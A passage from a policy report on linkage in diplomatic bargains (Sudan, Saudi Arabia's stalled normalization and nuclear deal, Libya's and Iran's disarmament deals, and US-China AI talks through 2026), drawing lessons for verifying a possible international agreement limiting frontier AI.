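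Sudan's finances got worse. By late 2023 its external debt had reached $66.8 billion, at least half of it interest, according to the Sudan Tribune. The Sudan Tribune's *Sudan halts foreign-funded projects amid debt crisis, conflict* (2025) reported that the government suspended foreign-funded development projects in March 2025 because of its arrears and the war. In August 2026 officials were still working on a plan for debt relief.

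The United States has also brought back some of the old restrictions under another law. In April 2025 the State Department determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, and in June it ended most aid, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Sudan did not meet the conditions for avoiding a second round of sanctions, which the department published in July 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control* (2026) explains. Washington must oppose loans to Sudan from international institutions, as it did before 2020. The Washington Institute's *What New U.S. Sanctions Mean for the Sudan Civil War* predicts little practical effect, because Sudan has no active loans from these institutions.

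A frontier-AI agreement could face the same trouble with poor states that signed mainly for aid or debt relief. They might agree quickly, but later governments that had no part in the bargain would have to admit inspectors and refuse forbidden data centers. Continuing payments of the kind Kapstein recommends would help only if the payers kept them up through coups and disputes over other matters.

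*Sudan's Burhan pledges support for US peace efforts in letter to Trump* (Nibramich, 2026) reports that Burhan wrote to Trump in October 2026 to support American efforts to end the war. The army and the RSF were still fighting over towns in western Sudan. Even if Burhan signed an agreement with Israel now, he could carry it out only in the part of the country that his army controls.

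## Saudi Arabia: a larger offer that has not secured normalization

Saudi Arabia is the state Washington has most wanted to bring into the Accords. It has the Arab world's richest economy and is the guardian of Islam's two holiest sites, so its recognition of Israel would probably influence other Muslim governments more than recognition by any state that joined in 2020. Presidents Biden and Trump both offered it more than the UAE got. By December 2026 the kingdom had obtained much of what they offered but had still not recognized Israel.

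### The bundle of 2023

In its talks with the Biden administration, Saudi Arabia wanted an American commitment to defend it, help with nuclear power, easier access to advanced weapons and some progress for the Palestinians. The defense commitment was the hardest part for Washington, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and many senators distrusted the kingdom. American officials hoped that Saudi normalization with Israel would win them over and help get the whole package through Congress.

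The proposed deal was vague about the Palestinians. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's de facto ruler, told Fox News in September 2023 that a deal was getting closer every day and that he hoped it would "ease the life of the Palestinians". Diplomats also thought Saudi Arabia and Israel were close to a deal, according to *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (Gardner, 2026). Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the interview.

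### How the war in Gaza raised the price

Riyadh paused the talks early in the war and hardened its language as the fighting went on (TRENDS MENA's *Saudi Arabia says no Israel normalization without Palestinian state*). In February 2025, Trump told reporters that the Saudis were not demanding a Palestinian state. The Saudi foreign ministry contradicted him almost at once, saying it still required one, with East Jerusalem as its capital (The Forward's *Contradicting Trump, Saudi Arabia says no change in its demand*).

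Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament, but its rulers still worry about public anger. Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli specialist on the Gulf, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's Saudi-Israel push faces realities of Yemen, elections* that Arab governments keep the Palestinian issue central because it helps them stay stable. On this view, the war made recognizing Israel riskier at home, and the crown prince now needs a visible gain for the Palestinians to justify it.

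It is less clear how large a gain Saudi Arabia requires. Its foreign ministry has demanded a Palestinian state, while other accounts of the Saudi position mention only an irreversible or credible path to one. The difference leaves some room to negotiate. After the crown prince refused Trump at the White House in November 2025, an American official said the prince had "never said no to normalization" and had left open the possibility of doing it later, according to Raw Story's *'Disappointment and irritation': Saudi crown prince slaps down Trump over Israel strategy*.

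In 2020 Washington could make up for what Israel would not give by adding American concessions. It cannot do so for this part of the bundle, because only Israel can commit itself to accepting a Palestinian state, and Netanyahu's government opposed one. *Trump’s regional blueprint* (Berda, 2026) describes Trump as frustrated with that government and eager for Netanyahu to form a different coalition. In August 2026 a source close to the Saudi royal house told Israel's Channel 12 that normalization would come only after Netanyahu's government left office (NEWSru.co.il, *Представитель Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

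### What Washington gave without normalization

| Part of the bundle | American steps in 2025 and 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defense commitment | Strategic Defense Agreement and major non-NATO ally status, November 2025 | A treaty approved by the Senate |
| Advanced arms | Package of nearly $142 billion announced in May 2025; sale of 48 F-35s approved in September 2026 | Delivery of the F-35s |
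| Civil nuclear cooperation | Talks completed in November 2025; agreement signed in July 2026 | Entry into force |
| Path to a Palestinian state | None that met Saudi terms | An Israeli commitment |

The kingdom also gained access to advanced AI chips. The F-35 sale, worth up to $24.3 billion, went ahead despite an American intelligence warning that China might gain access to the technology, according to Ynetnews' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). A similar worry about China had helped stall the Emirati purchase.

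These grants weakened the linkage by raising Saudi Arabia's reservation value, which is what it gets without recognizing Israel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Riyadh values the defense commitment at 4, the arms at 3 and the nuclear agreement at 3, and values recognizing Israel at −6 before the war and −9 after. If Washington offers all three only in return for recognition, Riyadh gains 10 − 6 = 4 before the war and 10 − 9 = 1 after it, so it accepts either way. If Washington instead grants the defense commitment and the arms separately, Riyadh has 7 without recognizing Israel. Recognition would then bring it only the nuclear agreement, for a net result of 3 − 6 = −3 even before the war, so it refuses.

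Washington has given away less than the numbers suggest. A defense treaty ratified by the Senate would be worth more than the 2025 agreement, which a later president could more easily ignore. But the war may have made Saudi Arabia unwilling to recognize Israel in return for anything the United States could offer. If so, withholding the arms would not have produced normalization.

Washington also had economic reasons to be generous. In November 2025 the crown prince promised to raise Saudi investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion, and American companies get large orders for arms and reactors. Saudi Arabia could therefore get much of the bundle by paying for it, which was far less controversial at home than recognizing Israel.

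Saudi Arabia may also need the American commitment less than it did in 2023. It signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan in September 2025. Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026) argues that the kingdom's main problem is now how to protect its interests when the United States is less predictable, rather than how to secure American protection.

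### The nuclear agreement and the condition added a day later

American companies cannot export reactors without a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The American and Saudi governments declared their negotiations complete during the crown prince's visit in November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On July 16, 2026, Trump signed the required determination that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on July 20, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on July 22 (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

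The terms favored Saudi Arabia. In 2009 the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear waste, the two routes to material for a bomb. The Saudi agreement calls for a two-year study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. If the study supports it, the United States might build and run the plant. The agreement also omits the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. It replaces the protocol with a bilateral arrangement that appears to cover only sites where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

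When the U.S. Department of Energy announced the agreement on July 22, it promised exports, jobs and a decades-long partnership, and did not mention Israel. Critics objected that the agreement might allow enrichment and that Washington had given up its leverage for normalization. Trump responded to both objections in a social media post on July 23, according to Axios' *Saudi Arabia nuclear deal hinges on Israel pact, Trump says* (2026). He wrote that there would be no enrichment, although the agreement's text left that possibility open, and that the deal was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Accords.

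The White House insisted the Saudis had known about the condition (Al-Monitor's *Trump stuns Saudis by pinning nuclear deal to Israel ties*, 2026). Yet the condition surprised the administration's own nuclear negotiators (NUS Middle East Institute's *Your Weekly Guide*, 2026). Netanyahu welcomed the prospect of Saudi membership as a "historic leap". Saudi Arabia did not reply publicly.

On August 24 the administration sent Congress the agreement the ministers had signed, without adding the new condition. A day later an American official told Gardner that the agreement would still go forward only if Saudi Arabia joined the Accords. But under American law it can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution blocking it, which Trump could veto. Henry Sokolski, who heads a nonproliferation research group, warned that this could let the agreement proceed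 without either normalization or a ban on enrichment.

The condition may also have made some critics more willing to let the agreement pass. Three days after Trump's post, the Republican senator John Kennedy said he was uncomfortable with the deal but added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." Senators who share that expectation have little reason to fight a text that would allow the deal.

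In October, two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. On December 1 they expected a vote within days, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) judged the resolution unlikely to pass both Republican-controlled chambers. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects the agreement to take effect later in December and notes that Saudi officials have avoided disputing Trump's condition. Democrats, who take over Congress in January, could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

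### Agreed in advance or added after signature

When two sides agree on a condition in advance, each can compare the whole deal, including that condition, with its reservation value. Sudan knew what would release its $335 million before it put the money in escrow, and the UAE itself proposed trading normalization for an end to annexation. Saudi Arabia's signature shows only that it preferred the nuclear agreement to having none, not that it would accept the same agreement if it also had to recognize Israel, which it had been refusing to do on Washington's terms since the war began.

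The White House can reasonably reply that Riyadh had long known Trump wanted normalization. Biden had also tried to tie nuclear cooperation to it. But this doesn't show that Riyadh agreed to the condition, which the two governments could easily have written down. Two letters accompanying the agreement remain classified and may contain such a condition, although the Arms Control Association thinks they probably concern enrichment.

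Adding a condition late can work once the other side has too much to lose by walking away. Saudi Arabia had not started building American reactors and could still turn to other suppliers, so it had little reason to give in. It could also wait to see whether Trump meant it. He could probably enforce the condition after the agreement takes effect, because individual exports still need federal approval. But he weakened the threat by sending the text to Congress unchanged and then approving the F-35s eight weeks after his post.

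Trump had introduced a condition in a similar way that spring. On May 25 he said that joining the Accords should be mandatory for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Pakistan, Egypt, Turkey and Jordan as part of a deal to end the war with Iran (Space War's *Trump links normalizing ties with Israel to Iran peace deal* (2026)). CNN's sources said he had not presented this as a formal condition when he spoke to the region's leaders (cited in Aaj News' *Saudi Arabia rules out Israel ties without Palestinian state*). Saudi Arabia repeated that it wanted a Palestinian state first.

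A government that expects Washington to demand more after signing will ask for its reward first, as Morocco did, or offer less. The problem would be worse in an AI agreement, because a state that had shown inspectors its data centers could not take back what they had learned if its partner then demanded more.

### The Saudi position at the end of 2026

The strongest new pressure on Saudi Arabia came from the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. They attacked Saudi oil facilities and airports in the autumn of 2026 and killed 13 people at Riyadh's main airport in October. Trump said the kingdom should accept Israeli help and that normalization might be on the table "maybe more than ever". The UAE had accepted Israeli missile defenses earlier that year.

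Riyadh did not follow publicly. On September 30 a flydubai aircraft bound for Israel made an emergency landing in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudis refused to let Israeli military aircraft collect the Israeli passengers, who left on another flydubai plane. Guzansky says the two countries have had contacts about the Houthis but that Saudi Arabia has avoided open ones because of public opinion. The main Saudi demand had not changed by December 1, when a Saudi envoy, Manal Radwan, told a meeting in The Hague that lasting security required a Palestinian state, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Five Priorities at Two-State Solution Alliance Meeting* (2026).

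### Kazakhstan and the search for new members

Kazakhstan, which already had diplomatic relations with Israel, was much easier to recruit. It announced in November 2025 that it would join, but in September 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *New York meeting signals renewed push to expand Abraham Accords* still described it as preparing to do so. Kazakhstan has said membership will not change its support for a Palestinian state alongside Israel.

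That month it attended a meeting in New York with the United States, Israel, the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco, the group's first since January 2023. They discussed cooperation on trade, technology, energy and water. More members could make such projects more useful, and a Muslim-majority country in Central Asia extends the group's reach beyond the Middle East.

Of the six states on Trump's May list, Egypt, Jordan and Turkey already have diplomatic relations with Israel, so joining would likewise require little change in policy, although the war has made any public gesture toward Israel politically harder. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan have no diplomatic relations with Israel. Neither does Kuwait, so its accession would be a real change of policy. Israel's ambassador to the UAE, Yossi Shelley, named Kuwait in September as a possible new member within four to six months (The Jerusalem Post's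 *Israeli envoy says Kuwait could join Abraham Accords within months*).

Kazakhstan's decision to join the Accords puts almost no pressure on Saudi Arabia to do the same. Accessions that require little of the new member could help indirectly if they made it harder for others to stay out, as happened with the Montreal Protocol. But that treaty restricted trade with outsiders, whereas the Accords withhold little that outsiders badly want, and Saudi Arabia has obtained approval for F-35s without joining.

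Cheap accessions would matter more in an AI agreement, because each would leave developers one fewer country to move to.

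## Libya and Iran: sanctions relief in return for weapons limits

Libya agreed in 2003 to give up weapons and admit inspectors, and Iran accepted limits and inspections in 2015, both mainly in return for sanctions relief. These bargains are a closer guide to an AI agreement than the Abraham Accords, which didn't require any state to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Neither bargain ended well for the government that accepted the limits. Libya surrendered its whole nuclear program, and its leader died in 2011 in a revolt that NATO aircraft supported. Iran kept a smaller program, but the United States left the deal in 2018, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026.

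### What Libya surrendered

After nine months of secret talks with American and British officials, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced on December 19, 2003, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The nuclear program was far from producing a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) that Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges through the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs, a process called enrichment. Components began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. Libya said it had enriched no uranium, and inspectors found nothing to contradict this. Libya had also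 received weapon design documents, but there was no sign that anyone had worked from them.

Giving up such a program cost Libya fairly little. The leading AI developers would be giving up something that already works and earns money.

According to the Arms Control Association, the United States removed the most important components of Libya's weapons programmes in early 2004, with British and Russian help. Libya also crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs, declared some 25 tonnes of mustard gas for destruction, and gave IAEA inspectors prompt access beyond what its agreements required. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had violated its obligations for years, but asked its director general to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", according to ElBaradei's (2004) letter to the Council. Libya so faced no new penalty for admitting what it had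 hidden. An AI agreement would probably need a similar amnesty, because a government with undeclared chips will not register them if it expects punishment.

Even with this cooperation, the inspectors could not reconstruct the whole program. They concluded that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with their findings, a phrase the IAEA uses when it can't confirm a statement but knows of nothing against it. After Gaddafi fell, the new Libyan government found chemical shells that he had never declared. The inspectors also worried that much of the Khan network's material, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form and was easy to copy. A trained AI model is also easy to copy, so inspectors who collected a state's chips could not be sure that it hadn't kept a copy of the model.

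### Payment in steps

The United States eased sanctions on Libya in stages as disarmament proceeded. It lifted a travel ban in February 2004, most trade sanctions in April and the rest in September. It kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until June 2006, partly because of an alleged Libyan plot to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince. The relief came through executive decisions, and no treaty set the schedule.

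The UN sanctions on Libya concerned a separate matter, the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people, and they had ended three months before the disarmament announcement. Libya promised each victim's family $10 million, of which it would pay $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its trade sanctions, and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list. This gave the families a financial interest in Libya's relief. The deadline for the last installment passed before the delisting, and Libya withheld the money until a wider settlement in 2008. Sudan's escrow account in 2020 also tied payment to relief.

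### The lesson of 2011

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. In March the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO's bombing helped the rebels defeat him. They killed him in October.

Other governments soon saw Libya's disarmament as a warning. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said the deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi, who had handed over his nuclear equipment, with Iran, which had kept its own. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, the North Koreans took it as a threat.

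A strong objection to this reading is that the revolt began over Gaddafi's rule at home, as part of a wave of uprisings across the Arab world. NATO intervened because his forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, not because he had disarmed. So little of his nuclear program worked in 2003 that he might well have had no usable bomb by 2011 even if he had kept it. But disarmament removed one possible reason for NATO to hesitate, and Washington had made no binding promise to leave him in power.

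Other governments' beliefs about why Gaddafi fell may matter more for later bargains than the actual cause. The lesson did not stop Iran from making a deal four years later, though it may have strengthened Iran's determination to keep its centrifuges. A state asked to stop developing advanced AI could likewise fear being weaker in a later dispute about something else, and sanctions relief does not address that fear.

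### Iran's limits and inspections

Iran completed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union in Vienna on July 14, 2015. It let Iran keep enriching uranium within limits. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

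| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site | No more than 5,060, of its oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Less than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Key centrifuge parts | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

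Iran also agreed to rebuild its Arak reactor so that it could not produce plutonium suitable for weapons. American officials estimated that these limits would keep Iran about a year away from enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The limits were meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran broke them. A limit on AI training would have a similar purpose, but in Gan's model the warning time would shrink as chips improved.

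Iran could dispute a request to visit an undeclared site for up to 24 days. Five of the eight members of a joint commission could then settle the matter, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues allows only 24 hours but requires a consensus that includes the United States and China, so either country could block access. Delay would matter more for AI, because uranium leaves traces that can survive weeks of cleaning, while someone running a forbidden training job could delete the evidence in far less time.

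### Relief only after verified steps

The parties set out five milestones. Negotiations ended on Finalization Day. The commitments took effect and preparations began on Adoption Day, in October 2015. Sanctions relief came on Implementation Day, once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, taken out the core of the Arak reactor and stopped enrichment at Fordow. The UN Security Council (2016) received the IAEA's confirmation on January 16, 2016, and ended its earlier nuclear sanctions on Iran the same day.

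Unlike the UAE with its F-35s, neither side had to rely on the other to act later. But the steps were not equally durable. The European Union agreed to terminate its main economic sanctions, while the United States agreed only to stop applying its own and to seek legislation ending some of them later. It was to seek that legislation on the fourth milestone, Transition Day, which Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) puts no later than October 18, 2023. On the same day, Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol on wider inspections. Each side had therefore postponed for eight years the step that needed its legislature. The final milestone, Termination Day, would end the Security Council's role by October 18, 2025.

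### How UN sanctions could return

The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they agreed on a procedure, known as snapback, under which the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A party that alleged a serious breach first had to go through a dispute process, which could take 35 days (15 in the joint commission, 15 with ministers or an advisory panel, and 5 back in the commission). It could then notify the Council, which would have 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. The United States, Britain or France could each veto that resolution and bring the sanctions back.

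Snapback is a clear case of enforcement linkage, and Iran had one of its own. It declared in the text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments "in whole or in part". Each side could therefore answer a breach by withdrawing what it had given. The weakness was that snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once and would probably end the nuclear limits too, so it was too severe a punishment for a small violation. (The contracts that companies had already signed with Iran were protected.)

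An AI agreement could also benefit from reversing the vote, so that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Neither the United States nor China, acting alone, could then block an inspection of its own territory.

### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

The Obama administration never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty. Republicans, nearly all of whom opposed the deal, held 54 of the 100 seats, so it could not have won the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in July 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become physically impossible.

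The administration also argued that the deal did not legally need ratification because it was a set of political commitments and not a binding agreement. The text supports this by describing the measures on both sides as "voluntary". Senior US officials had to support the deal in public, but a footnote limits this duty to members of the administration, so it did not bind Congress.

The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on July 20. New Zealand's foreign minister said this gave the agreement "international legal force", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The endorsement gave snapback a legal basis but did not stop a later president from restoring American sanctions. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal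 "with the stroke of a pen".

Congress could still review the deal by law. In September, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The House voted 269–162 against approving the deal. The deal survived because its opponents lacked the votes to overcome a Democratic filibuster and a certain veto, much as the F-35 sale to the UAE survived in 2020.

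### From withdrawal to war

President Trump left the deal on May 8, 2018, without using its dispute process, and restored American sanctions in two stages over the next six months. The IAEA had found Iran within the main limits, except on two occasions in 2016 when it had slightly too much heavy water. Trump objected to the terms because the limits expired and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

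The other parties stayed in the deal, but they could not replace what Iran had lost, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms left. The relief had been disappointing even before that, because many banks feared that the sanctions would return. The deal permitted Iran's national airline to buy aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, but it received only three of the 180 it ordered.

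Iran waited a year and then abandoned its limits one at a time. It exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and 60% in April. It also cut inspectors' access. Iran probably breached the limits gradually to press the Europeans for economic help while keeping open the option of returning to the deal. The Biden administration and Iran negotiated over restoring the deal in 2021 and 2022 but failed to agree.

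The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other Security Council members said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered it on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so would have expired on Termination Day. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the 15 votes, and the old UN sanctions returned at the end of September. The procedure worked as designed, although Iran, Russia and China called its use invalid. It restored none of the nuclear limits, which Iran had abandoned years earlier.

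Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attack destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing Khamenei, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over the nuclear program.

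On June 17, 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that again exchanged sanctions relief for nuclear limits. It called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil immediately, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). As in 2015, Washington would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum left much vague, and The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) notes that it postponed the nuclear program, among other issues, to a second phase of talks. American strikes resumed on July 7. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first. On December 1, Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026)).

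In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. Its last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg, a figure that EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates to June 13, 2025. Nobody outside Iran has since verified where the material is. In 2015 the American ambassador to the UN said the deal would eliminate most of a stockpile large enough for ten weapons. In 2025 the head of the IAEA also said Iran had enough uranium for ten weapons, and this uranium was much closer to weapons grade.

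Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling, and it has other reasons to hide its uranium. But an AI agreement would still have to address the fear that monitoring could help an attacker, since a register of data centers would also be a list of targets.

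### What each side could undo

| Commitment | Who could reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Libya's surrender of equipment | Libya, by buying or building it again | Probably years |
| US sanctions relief for Libya | Mostly the president | Days or weeks |
| Libya's removal from the terrorism list | The US government, after a new finding of support for terrorism | Weeks or months |
| Iran's limits on enrichment | Iran | Weeks to exceed the first limits, under two years to reach 60% |
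| US sanctions relief for Iran | The president | At once on paper, up to six months in practice |
| UN sanctions relief for Iran | Any remaining party, unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief | 30 days after notification |

Libya made a commitment that was very hard to reverse in return for concessions that Washington could easily withdraw. Washington did not withdraw them while Gaddafi remained at peace with it, but he had little protection if that changed. Iran stored its spare centrifuges at home under IAEA monitoring, so it could restart when the United States left the deal. In the invented example at the start of this report, the right to drop the limit protected B only if B could resume its program without loss or penalty. Iran could resume, but it had lost years of progress, and resuming brought more sanctions and eventually war.

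States that offer sanctions relief want weapons limits that are hard to reverse. Libya's disarmament survived the fall of the government that had agreed to it, while Iran had reversed most of its concessions within three years of the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same choice between permanent and reversible limits when deciding what to do with surplus chips. Destroying them would protect other states if the agreement collapsed, but storing them under seal would make it easier for a distrustful government to sign.

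### Would ratification have saved the Iran deal?

Those who blame the deal's legal form argue that a president would have suffered more political damage from leaving a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate had approved. Banks might also have trusted the relief more, and Iran would have had more to lose by cheating. But ratification does not guarantee that a treaty lasts. President George W. Bush withdrew from a ratified missile-defense treaty with Russia in 2002 without asking the Senate.

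The September 2015 vote is a more serious problem for this view. Even if all 42 senators who blocked the resolution of disapproval had voted for a treaty, it would have fallen 25 votes short. The senators who opposed the deal mostly objected to what it allowed, and many wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, which Iran had refused to do for years. Obama's realistic choice was therefore between an unratified deal and no deal.

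Opposition would not necessarily have ended every version of the deal. Hillary Clinton, who lost narrowly to Trump in 2016, had supported it, and Trump himself kept it going for more than a year. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump rejects return to June MoU terms, Hormuz tensions escalate* reports that critics also called Trump's own 2026 memorandum too soft on Iran, so such complaints did not always stop a president from signing.

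The narrow agenda probably contributed to the opposition. The negotiators left out missiles and armed groups because adding them might have made agreement with Iran impossible, which is the danger Sebenius described. But the omission made the deal look worse to American critics, who also cared about those issues. A frontier-AI agreement that ignored the other quarrels between Washington and Beijing could meet the same objection in Congress.

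Opposition to the deal's terms explains the US withdrawal better than the lack of ratification does. The lack of ratification mattered more when Biden tried to revive the deal, because Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw again, and Biden could not give one.

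## The United States and China: AI talks beside tariffs and chips, 2024 to 2026

No agreement between the United States and China limits frontier AI, and neither government is known to have offered the other anything in return for one. They have talked about AI since 2024, often in the same week as they talked about tariffs or chips, and have sometimes announced the results together. Shared timing and joint announcements are not enough for linkage, which requires one concession to depend on another, as when the UAE offered Israel normalization in return for an end to annexation.

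### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

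The talks have probably come closest to explicit linkage in Geneva, where China wanted a concession on chips from a meeting about safety. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says an exchange of chips for safety was rejected that year. He does not say how specific the proposal was.

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was brief and non-binding, and neither side gave up anything it wanted, so neither needed a concession on another issue in return. Trump took office two months later. The planned second round of the AI dialogue never reached the agenda, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center.

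### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did make deals on trade. In Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year tariff truce and a suspension of export controls on rare earths, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). China supplies most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic products. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still pressing Beijing to "fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm goods, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

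Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China agreed to buy American farm products and Boeing jets, and the two sides agreed to set up a Board of Trade. Their only agreement on AI was to hold talks. China's foreign ministry said on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

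Better sources contradict some news aggregators' reports that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. The Chinese ministry mentioned a dialogue but no pact. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration, which would be odd if the two governments had already negotiated a pact.

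American officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether chips came up in Beijing. On May 14 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day he said the two sides "did not talk about" them, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Trump told reporters that the issue had not come up, then that it had, and that "something could happen on that".

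During the visit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Under US rules issued in January, the government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. Neither condition concerns AI safety, so although the timing might suggest an unspoken exchange of chips for dialogue, the terms of sale do not support that reading. Washington had put the H200 on sale without asking for any restraint on AI, much as it approved F-35s for Saudi Arabia without getting normalization with Israel.

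### Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks. On September 20, four days before Xi's talks at the White House, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York to discuss trade, and they also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

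The New York talks covered both trade and AI, but nothing published since then shows that the two governments settled them jointly. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's visit. Item five includes reciprocal tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods. Item seven sets up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Item eight welcomes two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so two items appearing on the same list is not evidence that they are linked. The ministry states no condition connecting any of the items, including the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue.

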